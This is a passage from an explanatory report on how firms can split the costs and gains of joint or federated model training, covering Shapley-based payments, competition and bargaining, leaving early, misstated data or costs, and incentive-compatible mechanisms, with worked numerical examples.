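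Each member gets a share of the combined predictions based on its contribution and can buy more. If member i has weight φᵢ, a payment of pᵢ buys extra predictions worth pᵢ/(1 − φᵢ), so members that contributed more get a better price. Suppose three members have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third pays 0.4, it gets extra predictions worth 0.5. The first two split the 0.4 in proportion to their weights, receiving 0.25 and 0.15. A member with money can therefore get most or all of the combined predictions, but one without money still gets something for its data.

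The weights add up across members, so each member's Shapley value is its weight, which takes little computation. But a high weight doesn't always mean that the others need the member. If two members have identical models, both may get a high weight even though the group would lose nothing if one left.

Another way to keep members in without money is to change each one's influence on the model. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) let each member estimate how accurate the joint model would be on the member's own test data if the server gave its updates more or less weight. The member reports these estimates and the lowest accuracy it will accept, and the server looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying everyone. This may help when a member's data are unusual, but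 more weight for one member leaves less for the others, and the method doesn't account for what each member spends.

### The cost of working out contributions

*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) lists several early rules for sharing profits, including equal shares, shares based on what each member could achieve alone, and shares based on the Shapley value. These rules differ a good deal in how much the coalition must know to apply them. Any rule based on marginal contributions, such as the Shapley value, requires the coalition to estimate how good the model would be without some of the members.

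Huang, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, compared four such rules for organisations that sell services based on their joint model. They simulated five members with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Every member chose how many images to contribute, weighing its share of the profit against the loss of privacy. The four rules divided the profit as follows:

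- **Equal:** every member gets the same share.
- **Proportional:** shares depend on the number of correctly labelled images.
- **Leave-one-out:** shares depend on how much accuracy would fall if the member left.
- **Shapley:** shares depend on the average improvement over all groups the member could join.

Equal shares gave members with good labels no reason to contribute more than the rest, but they did contribute more under the other three rules. Leave-one-out generally produced the most accurate model, but it could concentrate the work on a few members. When all five members had equally good data, three contributed nothing, because their data would have added almost nothing to what the other two supplied.

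Testing every possible combination of contributions in this simulation would have taken 10²⁰ training runs, so the researchers fitted a curve to a smaller number of results. The number is so large because each member could contribute any number of images up to 10,000. If the members have already decided what to contribute, an exact Shapley calculation needs only one model for every possible group, which means 7 models for three members and 31 for five. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 members, which would require more than a million models. Sampling only some of the groups reduces the number but can still take thousands of evaluations.

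Training even seven models can be too expensive. On the squared curve, the three firms would have to spend another 13.0 million to train the six models other than the joint one, more than twice the cost they want to split. Leave-one-out would need only the three models that each lack one firm, but these would still cost 9.5 million.

The firms could instead estimate the values from small trial runs. With a tenth of each firm's data, training all seven models would cost 0.19 million under the squared curve. In the example, the differences in value between groups would be about three times as large as with the full data, but the firms could correct for this because every difference grows by the same factor. Real data would fit such a curve less neatly, but the firms don't need exact values to stay together. Each Shapley payment could be off by up to 1.9 million and the division would still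 be in the core, as long as the errors cancelled out.

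## How do competition and bargaining power change the split?

If the members of a coalition compete for customers, a firm can lose from joint training even though its own model improves, because its rivals also get better models and may use them to take some of its sales. To apply the stand-alone test, the firm has to compare its profit when every firm has the joint model with its profit when each has only the model it trained alone.

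Tsoy and Konstantinov make this comparison for firms that use machine learning to lower their production costs, like the taxi companies in their running example. A firm with n units of data can produce one unit of its product for

c(n) = a + b/n^β.

Here, a is the cost with a perfect model, and b/n^β is the extra cost of having limited data. A higher β means an easier learning task, because the extra cost falls faster as the firm gets more data. The number γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 if they don't compete to 1 if customers see no difference between them.

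In one version of the model, each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. With two firms, firm i produces

qᵢ = (2 − γ − 2cᵢ + γcⱼ)/(4 − γ²)

and earns a profit of qᵢ², where cⱼ is its rival's cost. If the products are identical, a fall in the rival's cost hurts a firm half as much as an equal fall in its own cost helps it. The firm should therefore share data only if its own cost would fall by more than half as much as its rival's.

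For any γ, the condition for sharing all data is

(2 − γ) × (1/nᵢ^β − 1/n^β) > γ × (1/nⱼ^β − 1/nᵢ^β),

where n is the two firms' combined data. The left side depends on how much sharing lowers the firm's own cost, and the right side on the cost advantage it gives up. A firm with less data than its rival has no advantage to give up, so it always gains. The larger firm gains only if its rival holds more than a certain share of the combined data. Their conditions give these thresholds:

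| Similarity of products (γ) | Firms choose quantities, easy task (β = 1) | Firms choose quantities, harder task (β = 1/2) | Firms choose prices, easy task (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 37% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 40% | 50% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the threshold rises as products become more similar and as the task becomes easier, and that it is at least as high when firms compete on price as when they compete on quantity. The difficulty of the task matters much less than the market in these cases. When products are identical, the task is easy and firms compete on quantity, the larger firm shares only if it has less than 1.41 times as much data as its rival.

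The thresholds also depend on how customers respond to lower prices. If customers spend a fixed share of their income on the two firms' identical products, cheaper production doesn't raise the firms' total revenue. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that in this case the firm with more data never gains from sharing. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models firms that decide whether to share data before they invest in capacity, and also finds a threshold that depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

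### Adding the training bill

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that training is free. An invented example with two firms shows what happens in their model when training costs money. The firms sell identical products, choose quantities and have production costs of 0.4 + 0.2/n. The larger firm holds 2 units of data and the smaller one holds 1.

With separate models, the larger firm has a production cost of 0.5 and earns 0.040 before training costs, while the smaller firm has a production cost of 0.6 and earns 0.010. With a joint model, each firm has a production cost of 0.467 and earns 0.0316 before training costs. Sharing would therefore lower the larger firm's profit by 0.0084 and raise the smaller firm's by 0.0216.

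Suppose any training run costs 0.010, however much data it uses. Tsoy and Konstantinov treat a + b as the cost of producing without machine learning, and it is also 0.6 here, so the smaller firm won't train alone. The larger firm would train alone and net 0.0300, so it joins only if it pays at most 0.0016 of the joint bill. A minus sign in the table means the larger firm receives money.

| Arrangement | Larger firm pays | Smaller firm pays | Larger firm nets | Smaller firm nets |
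|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 |
| Equal split | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0266 | 0.0266 |
| Data-proportional split | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0249 | 0.0283 |
| Least the larger firm accepts | 0.0016 | 0.0084 | 0.0300 | 0.0232 |
| Equal net gains | −0.0050 | 0.0150 | 0.0366 | 0.0166 |
| Most the smaller firm accepts | −0.0116 | 0.0216 | 0.0432 | 0.0100 |

The larger firm refuses both the equal and the data-proportional split. The smaller firm has to pay at least 0.0084, which is 84% of the bill, and would pay up to 0.0216, which covers the whole bill plus 0.0116 to the larger firm. Bargaining power determines where in this range they settle. The smaller firm pays the minimum if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the maximum if the larger firm makes that offer.

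The more a training run costs, the more willing the larger firm is to cooperate, because it saves more by not paying for its own run. If a run costs less than 0.0084, the larger firm refuses to cooperate without a side payment, even if the smaller firm pays for the whole run. An equal split works if a run costs between about 0.017 and 0.028. A split in proportion to data never works, because the larger firm pays two thirds of the cost. If a run were expensive enough for the saving to make up for the larger firm's lost advantage, that firm would do better to produce without a model.

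Customers would gain from joint training in this example, since the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when two firms compete on quantity, sharing raises the total welfare of firms and customers if the firms' production costs differ by no more than γ/6. The difference here is 0.1, below the limit of 0.17. A public body could therefore have good reason to pay the larger firm to take part, although their result leaves out the cost of training.

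A coalition can also build payments between rivals into the training itself. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026) let organisations choose how much artificial data to generate for a joint model. In each pair, the organisation whose model fits its own data better receives compensation from the other, at a rate that reflects how strongly the two compete. The payments sum to zero if the two members of each pair compete equally strongly with each other. In tests on three image datasets, stronger competition reduced both the amount of data generated and total welfare, while a higher compensation rate increased both. But a good fit may only mean that an organisation's data are easy to predict, not that they help its rivals.

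### Exchanging part of the data

The larger firm might accept a deal without money if it could share only some of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction that two equally strong bargainers will agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal.

They prove that the smaller firm shares all its data, provided data can save only a small part of the firms' margin. A slightly larger firm also shares nearly everything, but a much larger one shares almost nothing. The fraction of its data that the much larger firm shares is roughly proportional to (n₂/n₁)^(β+2), where n₁ is the amount of data it has and n₂ is the amount its rival has. With identical products and an easy task, a firm with ten times as much data as its rival would share about 0.1% of it.

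In the two-firm example, the larger firm would share about 13% of its data and receive all of the smaller firm's. Before training costs, profits would be 0.0433 and 0.0137, so both would gain. But the firms would then have different data, so each would have to train its own model. The smaller firm would gain 0.0037 from the exchange and pay 0.010 for its training run. To cover that cost it would need far more data, which the larger firm would lose money by providing. When training is expensive, the firms do better with one joint model and a payment between them.

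#### Equal gains for every firm

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete on the quality of their models, such as travel sites that recommend hotels. A model's precision P is the chance that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. The firm's market share is proportional to P^r, where r measures how sensitive customers are to precision. Its profit is its market share times its precision.

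All the firms together earn most if they share everything, but some of them may lose. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that as long as no firm has received all the data, there is some way to give every firm more and leave them all better off. They then look for contracts that raise every firm's profit by the same percentage. The best of these gives all the data to the firm that started with the most and gives every other firm just enough to satisfy

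P(Nᵢ) = P(nᵢ) × P(n)/P(n₁),

where nᵢ is what firm i started with, Nᵢ is what it ends up with, n₁ is what the largest firm started with and n is the total. Every firm's precision rises by the same factor, so no firm gains market share at another's expense. The firms don't need to agree on r to work out the contract. If extra data bring diminishing returns, they also have no reason to under-declare what they hold.

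The researchers tested this contract on booking records from the travel site Expedia. They trained random forests, a common type of prediction model, to guess which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer had booked. They divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms, each with 60% to 90% as many bookings as the next larger one. Profits rose by 8% with two very unequal firms and an easy version of the task that allowed several guesses, and by up to 68% with several firms of similar size and only one guess. Gains also rose with the number of firms, but the researchers attribute this to how they divided a fixed number of bookings.

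The contract benefits firms less when one firm already has most of the data. Suppose that firms A, B and C from the earlier example were rivals and that precision followed the example's value curve. A would receive all 13 units of the other firms' data, B would receive 1.1 units and C would receive 0.24. Each firm's model would become 2.9% more valuable, which is the largest gain A can get from the other firms' data.

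Colin-Mourre and colleagues also leave out the cost of using the data. A's model would be worth 1.0 million euros more, but training it on 49 units instead of 36 would cost A another 1.3 million on the linear curve or 2.76 million on the squared one. A should therefore refuse unless the others help pay. The three firms would also need three training runs, so the contract seems better suited to models that are cheap to train.

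#### Barter without money

Some organisations can't pay each other for data. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, give the example of university laboratories, where selling datasets is often illegal or considered unethical. Firms may also prefer barter when they can't tell how much a dataset is worth.

In Yang and Kandasamy's model, two members each give the other a copy of one dataset. A member's utility is the number of datasets it holds minus, for each rival, β times the number that rival holds. Here β measures how strongly the two compete. An exchange therefore raises each party's utility by 1 − β and lowers their other rivals' utility.

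Suppose three firms compete at β = 0.6. When two of them swap a dataset, each gains 0.4 and the third loses 1.2. If all three pairs swap, each firm receives two datasets and its two rivals receive four in total, so each firm ends up 0.4 worse off. But a firm that stayed out while the other two swapped would lose 1.2, so all three should take part.

Yang and Kandasamy propose a procedure in which a planner arranges exchanges first between the members that compete least. The planner also reschedules earlier exchanges if this lets a pair trade more. Each member does best by accepting every proposal if the others do too, and a member that joins is never worse off than if it had stayed out while the others traded. As the example shows, it can still be worse off than if no one had traded.

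The model assumes that every dataset is equally valuable to everyone, which matters a great deal when one firm has more data. In the two-firm example, swapping one unit of data for another would reduce the larger firm's profit from 0.040 to 0.0357, because the swap would lower its rival's costs by three times as much as its own. Even a very small equal swap would hurt the larger firm. Under barter, each member also pays for its own training.

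### Who makes the offer and who can refuse

With three or more competitors, the outcome also depends on the negotiation rules. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's main version, the firm with the most data proposes a coalition first. The firms it invites answer in order of size, and a single refusal defeats the proposal. If a coalition forms, its members leave the negotiation. Otherwise, the first firm can try other combinations, and then the next largest firm gets its turn. Each firm works out in advance how the others will respond.

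They simulated this negotiation 10,000 times for each setting, with three or four firms that differed moderately or strongly in size. With three moderately unequal firms, the average coalition had nearly three members when products were very different and about 1.5 when they were almost identical, which is the average when two firms train together and the third trains alone. With four firms, the average fell from roughly 3.5 to 2. Greater differences in size led to smaller coalitions. An easier learning task also led to smaller coalitions, but with three firms it changed the average by only about 0.001.

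Being able to propose first is of little use to a firm that doesn't want partners. Suppose firms A, B and C sold identical products and their production costs fell with the square root of their data. A would do best if everyone trained alone, so it would propose nothing. B could then invite C, but B has more than twice as much data as C and would lose by sharing it. C would gain a lot from joining either firm, but both would refuse.

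A veto has a similar effect. Under a treaty in which either every firm shares or none does, the firm with the most data decides, because it has the most to lose. Firm A would agree to such a treaty only if γ were below about 0.09, meaning the firms hardly compete.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider an open treaty, in which only the firms that sign share data with each other. A firm always gains by joining a group that has more data than it does. Any coalition that forms therefore includes every firm with less data than its largest member, so the firms that stay out have the most data.

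#### What happens to a firm that stays out

Competition makes what a firm gains by training alone depend on what the other firms do, not just on its own data, so the others can change its decision by threatening to train without it. If A expected B and C to train together, it would rather join B than compete against the two of them together. Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that this fear can be unfounded. B would do worse with C than alone, so A can ignore the threat.

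Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, assume the worst case for a breakaway group, in which the firms outside it share all their data with each other. They find that stability depends on how customers choose between models. If customers always choose the most accurate one, there is always an exchange that no group wants to leave. That exchange may exclude some firms, since two firms that split a market equally would each drop from a half to a third of it if they let in a third firm with an equally good model.

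If customers tend to prefer better models but don't always choose the best one, there may be no stable exchange. A slightly better model then wins a few more customers, so a firm may give away a lot of data for a little in return, and such lopsided deals can break up any existing coalition. Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange always exists if the members of each coalition divide their combined revenue equally. This would go much further than sharing the cost of training, and competition authorities might well object, because rivals that pool their revenue have less reason to compete.

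A coalition could also keep rivals apart. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) proposes that no organisation should contribute to a competitor or to a competitor's supporters. This could work for hospitals in different cities, but firms that all sell the same product would have no one to train with.

### Demands after the money is spent

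A firm has less bargaining power once it has paid for training. Suppose that in the two-firm example the smaller firm pays 0.0084, the larger one pays 0.0016, and the larger one runs the server. Once the model is ready, the larger firm could keep it and earn 0.0494, or hand over a copy and earn 0.0316, so it would want at least another 0.0178 to share the model. The smaller firm would earn only 0.0079 without the model, so it would pay up to 0.0237 more.

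The smaller firm's total payment would then be at least 0.0262, more than the 0.0216 that joint training is worth to it. If the firm expects such a demand, it should refuse from the start, even though a deal on the original terms would benefit it.

A contract can rule out new demands, but enforcing it takes time, and the larger firm could use the model in the meantime. A neutral server that gives every member the model at the same time would be safer. It could also hold the members' payments until then, so the smaller firm couldn't take the model and refuse to pay. Standard federated learning already gives some protection because every member downloads the current model in each round.

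### Leaving during training

The same feature makes it easier to leave early. A member can stop contributing after most of the improvement has happened and keep the latest model. Members may also leave because they have gained little from their effort so far. In the experiments in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, between 79% and 100% of members were worse off in total after 200 rounds than if they had used their own fully trained models from the start.

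This comparison makes leaving look better than it is, because it counts the accuracy of a member's own model but not the cost of training it. A firm that would have to pay for a large training run of its own has more reason to stay.

When members could limit their losses starting in the first round, all contributions fell to zero within 20 rounds in 56 of 57 runs with tight limits. Early in training, the joint model is far worse than a member's own fully trained model, so members reached their limits before the joint model could catch up. The grace period described earlier avoids this if members have fairly similar data.

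When members had very different data, training usually collapsed soon after the grace period ended. The researchers then let each member adapt the final layer of the joint model to its own data. On CIFAR-10, members did at least as well as they would have alone in 88% of cases, compared with 14% under the original method, but the joint model was 5.5 percentage points less accurate. On the easier MNIST digits, members did at least as well as alone in only 43% of cases. About half of the 30 members could already recognise at least 99% of their own digits, so they gained nothing from the joint model.

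A coalition could also ask for a deposit and return it at the end of training. The deposit would have to be more than a member could save by leaving early. A deposit that large might exclude members with little cash, such as small hospitals.

### Training again and again

Members that expect to train together again have another reason to keep their promises. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* models banks and hospitals that retrain their joint model every week or month as new records come in. If they train only once, the members that value accuracy least relative to their computing costs contribute nothing, at most one member contributes part of its data, and the rest contribute all of theirs.

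If they keep training, they can agree that some of the free riders will contribute too. As soon as anyone breaks the agreement, everyone goes back to acting selfishly for good. A member keeps its promise if

δ ≥ (cost of cooperating − cost of cheating once)/(cost after the breakdown − cost of cheating once),

where δ is how much it values the next round compared with this one. Suppose a member's total cost per round, including the cost of an inaccurate model, is 10 if it cooperates, 7 if it cheats while the others cooperate, and 12 after the breakdown. It should cooperate if δ is at least 3/5. Every member also pays the server a flat fee, which has no effect on this decision because members owe it either way.

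In a simulation with 200 members and δ = 0.8, the agreement reduced the number of free riders from 137 to 1. In another, it increased training data by 82%. These are best cases, since the model assumes that everyone can see what the others contribute and that members don't compete. The threat is also less convincing because, once someone has cheated, all the members would be better off forgiving the cheat and starting again. A member that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

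When the two firms are competitors, the price they agree on affects whether the deal lasts. Suppose they retrain their model every year, and the smaller firm pays its share only after receiving the model. If it doesn't pay, the larger firm never works with it again. When the smaller firm owes 0.0084, paying is worthwhile if its discount factor δ is at least 0.39. When it owes 0.0150, as it would under equal net gains, δ has to be at least 0.69. If the larger firm has used its bargaining power to charge the full 0.0216, the smaller firm gains nothing from future rounds and has no reason to pay.

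## What happens when firms misstate their data or costs?

Most rules for splitting the cost depend on something only the firm knows, such as how many records it holds or how much the model is worth to it. If that information affects what the firm pays, the firm has a reason to misstate it, and which misstatements benefit the firm depends on the rule. The table gives examples for the three firms, assuming that nobody checks and the other two are honest. Gains are in millions of euros.

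| Rule | Lie that pays | Example | Gain to the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-proportional split | Declaring too little data | A trains on 36 units but declares 18 | 0.92 |
| Payment of 0.12 million per unit of data | Padding the data | C adds 9 units of worthless records | 1.08 |
| Charge by gross gain | Understating the model's value | C puts its gain at 5 million instead of 15 million | 1.61 |
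| Two-thirds subsidy for costs | Inflating costs | A reports 4.6 million of computing instead of 3.6 million | 0.67 |

Declaring too little data differs from withholding it, because A still trains on everything it has. In federated learning, though, the lie makes the joint model slightly worse, because the server gives less weight to members that declare less. If the firms were estimating an average, the joint model would be only as good as a correctly weighted one trained on about 44 units. That would cost A 0.35 million, but A would still come out 0.57 million ahead. B and C would together pay 0.92 million more and also get the worse model.

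C gains much less from padding its data if it has to cover the computing for its own records, since processing 9 extra units costs 0.9 million on the linear curve. Understating the model's value is harder to discourage because the value depends on C's own business plans, which the others can't inspect. C also has a much stronger incentive to understate it under equal net gains, where it would keep two thirds of every euro it hid, so the lie in the table would save it 6.67 million.

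An equal split requires no reports, so the firms have nothing to misstate, but they can still supply poor data. Suppose each uncleaned record is worth a quarter of a clean one. If B skips cleaning its records, the model is worth 0.46 million less to each firm. B gains by skipping the cleaning if it costs more than 0.46 million, even though the three firms together lose 1.38 million in model value.

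### How hidden quality can empty a coalition

Poor data can also drive out the members with good data, just as bad cars can drive good ones out of the used-car market. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. This process, which economists call unravelling, can continue until only bad cars are left.

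Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, prove that the same can happen in joint training. In their model, all members want a model for the same task, but their data match the task to different degrees. The number θ measures the mismatch. It is the largest difference, for any model the members might train, between its error on a member's data and its error on the task itself. With high probability, training on n samples gives a model whose error exceeds the lowest possible by at most

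2 × [α/(1 + n)^γ + β + θ],

where α, β and γ depend on the learning problem. More data reduce the first term but do nothing about θ. For a joint model, θ is the average over all the samples in the coalition. Each sample costs its owner c, and each unit of error costs a member a.

A coordinator who knows everyone's θ can maximise total welfare by admitting all members but asking only those with the best data to contribute. In a slightly simplified version of this scheme, contributor j supplies

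N/L + (2a/c) × (θⱼ − average θ of the contributors),

where N is the total number of samples and L the number of contributors. Contributors with worse data supply more because they gain more from the joint model. The coordinator asks each of them for as much as it will accept, so joining leaves a contributor no better off than training alone.

If the coordinator has to ask members for their θ, every contributor claims the best possible quality to reduce the number of samples it owes. Suppose three contributors have θ of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the coordinator needs 300 samples and a/c is 500. If they are honest, they supply 90, 100 and 110 samples. If all three claim 0.01, each supplies 100. The first contributor was only just willing to supply 90. It must now supply ten more, and the slightly better mix of data is worth less than one sample to it, so it leaves. The second then has the better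 data of the two that remain, and it leaves for the same reason.

In general, a contributor stays only if it exaggerates the quality of its data at least as much as the average contributor does. They can't all exceed the average, so they must all exaggerate by the same amount. Since they all make the same claim, this is possible only if their data are equally good. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium without randomised choices, the coalition is either empty or contains only the contributor with the worst data.

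Such a complete collapse depends on contributors having no surplus from joining. In the three-firm example, A gains 2.24 million under an equal split on the squared curve, so it could tolerate some exaggeration by the others. Real coalitions with large gains from joint training are therefore probably less fragile than those in the model, though they may still lose the members with the best data.

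The remedy is to test members' data instead of asking members about them. The coordinator takes a small random sample from each member and compares it with a few samples from the actual task. For yes-or-no predictions, it reverses the labels in the member's sample, mixes the two sets and trains a model on the mixture. If the member's data match the task, similar examples in the two sets now have opposite labels, so no model can fit both. A closer fit therefore means that the member's data are a poorer match for the task.

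The coordinator then decides how much to ask of each member, leaving a margin for errors in the estimates. With high probability, it is an equilibrium for everyone to join. There may be other equilibria, and the proof doesn't rule out a group leaving together. Each firm must also send out a few records for the test, and if it could choose which ones, it would presumably send its cleanest.

### Why no rule does everything

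An ideal rule would make honesty each firm's best choice whatever the others reported, be efficient (always lead to the highest total welfare), and collect exactly the project's cost. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, credit Green, Kohlberg and Laffont with proving in 1976 that, in general, no rule can do all three.

The earlier example of a model with a fixed cost of 6 million shows the conflict between encouraging honesty and getting the model built. Four firms valued the model at 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.4 million. If they paid in proportion to the values they stated, honest firms would pay 2.28, 1.63, 1.17 and 0.91 million. This would cover the cost, so the model would be built, but each firm could save money by understating its value. Under Mazorra's procedure, honesty is each firm's best choice and there is never a deficit, but in this case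 the model would not be built.

The last option is to charge each firm only the amount by which the other firms' combined values fall short of the cost. The first firm pays 0.3 million because the other three value the model at 5.7 million in total. The rest pay nothing because, for each of them, the other firms' combined values exceed the 6 million cost. Each firm does best by reporting its value honestly, and the model gets built, but 5.7 million of the cost remains unpaid.

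This last rule is one of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms. If members can have any preferences, every efficient rule that gives them no reason to lie is a VCG mechanism, and none always balances the budget. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* attributes this result to Green and Laffont (1977). Capitaine and colleagues find that VCG payments would also prevent unravelling, but at least one member would have to receive money, which their setting doesn't allow.

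VCG mechanisms are also vulnerable to collusion. In the example, the second firm could claim a value of 3.0 million at no cost to itself, and the first firm would then pay nothing either. Partly for this reason, Moulin and Shenker prefer rules that cover the cost but give up some efficiency. Among these rules, the one based on the Shapley value loses the least efficiency in the worst case of any that also resist collusion, provided that adding a user never costs more when the group is larger. Moulin and Shenker point out that users with no outside funder must cover the cost themselves. Most coalitions of firms have no such funder.

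Settling for approximate results has limited benefits. *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2006) cites a proof that, even when costs are very simple, no rule that makes telling the truth each firm's best choice regardless of what the others do can guarantee both a fixed fraction of the cost and a fixed fraction of the highest possible welfare. A coalition could also settle for a rule under which telling the truth is best only if the others do so too. That makes more rules possible, but the same conflict usually returns if firms are free to stay out.

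### Paying each member what its data cost

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the requirement of budget balance. In their model, each member needs to keep its error on its own kind of data below a set limit, and values doing so at 1. A planner, such as a regulator or platform operator, calculates how many samples each member should contribute so that everyone stays below the limit at low cost.

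A member that misdescribes its data can change how much the planner asks it to contribute. The planner needs to know what each member's data look like because members can often fill each other's gaps with few samples. In one example, each of two members mostly sees the kind of case that the other rarely sees. One sample from each is usually enough for both, while a member working alone would need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error it can tolerate.

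Their pay-what-you-contribute rule removes the reward for doing so. Member i, which contributes mᵢ samples at a cost of cᵢ each, receives

pᵢ = cᵢ × mᵢ + Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is a constant. If the member is honest, it meets its target and ends up with 1 − cᵢmᵢ + cᵢmᵢ + Cᵢ = 1 + Cᵢ. A lie may change mᵢ, but the payment changes by the same amount as the cost, so the member can't do better than 1 + Cᵢ. It can do worse, if the lie leads the planner to collect too little of the data it needs.

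The rule works only if the planner already knows each member's cost per sample, because members who reported their own costs would gain by overstating them. Procaccia and colleagues argue that this assumption is often realistic, for example when a contract fixes the price of labelling or a platform meters computing. The planner must also be able to make members contribute what it asks for.

The planner pays for the samples, but it can recover some of the money by making the constants negative. For the three firms on the linear curve, it could reimburse everyone's computing and charge each firm a fixed 2.0 million, splitting the expected 6.0 million bill equally. If the firms' reports then required more data and raised the bill to 7.0 million, the planner would have to cover the extra 1.0 million. Charging the increase to the firm whose report caused it would give that firm a reason to change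 its report.

A different payment formula probably wouldn't help much. Finding the cheapest set of contributions is computationally intractable in general, so the planner has to use an approximation. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their rule is essentially the only one that gives two members sharing data this way no reason to lie, if a member's own report can affect its payment only through the contributions the planner calculates. They don't prove this for larger groups.

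### Contracts that make under-declaring unprofitable

Competitors have another reason to lie about their data. If they share through a central pool, a firm that declares only half its records can still use the other half for its own model, while its rivals get less. The equal-gain contract described earlier, which improves every firm's model by the same percentage, removes this temptation. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that under this contract a firm does better by declaring all its records than by declaring fewer, whatever the other firms declare, provided that each extra record improves a model by less than the one before.

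Large and small firms can both lose by understating their data, but for different reasons. If A, B and C were rivals and all reported honestly, each firm's model would improve by 2.9%. If A declared only 18 of its 36 units, it would still receive all 13 units of the others' data, but they would now appear to improve its model by 7.3%. The contract would therefore give B and C enough data to improve their models by 7.3% too, so A would have helped its rivals. If B declared only 4.5 of its 9 units, A's and C's models would each be 0.8% worse than if B had reported honestly, but B's own model would be 2.2% worse because B would receive so much less data.

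The proof allows firms to receive fractions of a record. If they can receive only whole records, a firm can gain slightly by under-declaring, but the gain is at most 0.06% in one example where the smallest firm has 100 records. In the Expedia data, extra records didn't always bring diminishing returns, so the researchers also searched directly for profitable lies. A single firm could gain at most 0.038% of its profit. When two firms lied at once, one of them could gain up to 1.42%.

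The contract avoids the impossibility result partly by giving up efficiency, since the firms would earn more in total if they shared everything. It also has no budget to balance, because no money changes hands. But it only deals with firms that under-declare their data. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that firms can't over-declare because they must hand over the records they claim to have, but a firm could hand over invented records. If B added 9 fake units to its 9 real ones, the contract would give it 6.2 units instead of 1.1.

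Barter can also discourage lies about costs. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes that each pair of members swap records one for one until the member who collected fewer has shared them all. Three members who collect 10, 6 and 2 records end up with 18, 14 and 6. A coordinator asks the members what data costs them and how much they benefit from it, then tells each how much to collect.

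Hakim and colleagues prove that members have no reason to lie about their data or costs, as long as the coordinator can enforce how much data each member collects. Under this exchange rule, changing these amounts couldn't make one member better off without making another worse off. Total welfare could still be higher, because the smaller members could use the records they don't receive, and copying those records is free. The model assumes that members don't compete and that all records are equally useful.

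### Payments for honest model updates

In federated learning, a firm can also lie through the updates it sends during training. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that members with different data may exaggerate their updates to move the joint model closer to the one they prefer. In an example with four members and a model with a single adjustable number, that number settles at 1.25 under honest training, while the first member would prefer 0. If the first member triples its updates, the number settles at 0.94. That member's loss (a measure of the model's error) falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the third member's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

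They propose that in every round each member pay

C × (the squared size of its own update − the average squared size of the others' updates).

The payments always sum to zero. For example, if C is 0.1 and three updates have squared sizes of 9, 1 and 1, the first member pays 0.8 and the others receive 0.4 each. If the others are honest, a member's best update differs only slightly from its honest one, and the member loses very little by being fully honest. The coalition has to double C to halve the exaggeration that remains worthwhile.

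This rule balances the budget exactly, but honesty is only approximately a firm's best choice, and only when the others are honest. The rule isn't designed to ensure that the right firms join or that they contribute the right amount of data. The proof assumes that members misreport only by exaggerating their updates or adding noise to them. The others would pay a member that did no training and sent an update of zero, so the coalition would need another way to deal with free riders.

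An honest member with unusual data may have to pay too, because its updates tend to be larger. The maximum payment per member shrinks as the coalition grows, as long as the members' data don't become more varied.

Chakarov and colleagues tested the payments by training models to recognise handwritten characters, judge the sentiment of tweets and predict the next letter in Shakespeare. Each test had three members, one of which exaggerated its updates. With a high enough C, exaggerating no longer benefited that member in the handwriting and Shakespeare tests. In the Twitter test, it had brought little benefit even before C was raised. The tests used neural networks, which don't meet the mathematical conditions of the proof, so the rule may work more widely than the theory guarantees.

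### Audits and technical checks

Even with a good payment rule, someone has to check that members do what they promised. Under pay-what-you-contribute, a firm could bill for samples it never used. If the firms pool their data, the coordinator can count the records, remove duplicates and test a random selection for errors. In federated learning the coordinator can't see the records, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest auditable logs of contributions or cryptographic proofs. A cryptographic proof can show that a firm ran a calculation correctly on certain data, but not that the data are accurate.

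The server can also limit the damage from false updates by taking the median of the members' updates instead of the average. Exaggeration had less effect in Chakarov and colleagues' tests when the server used the median.

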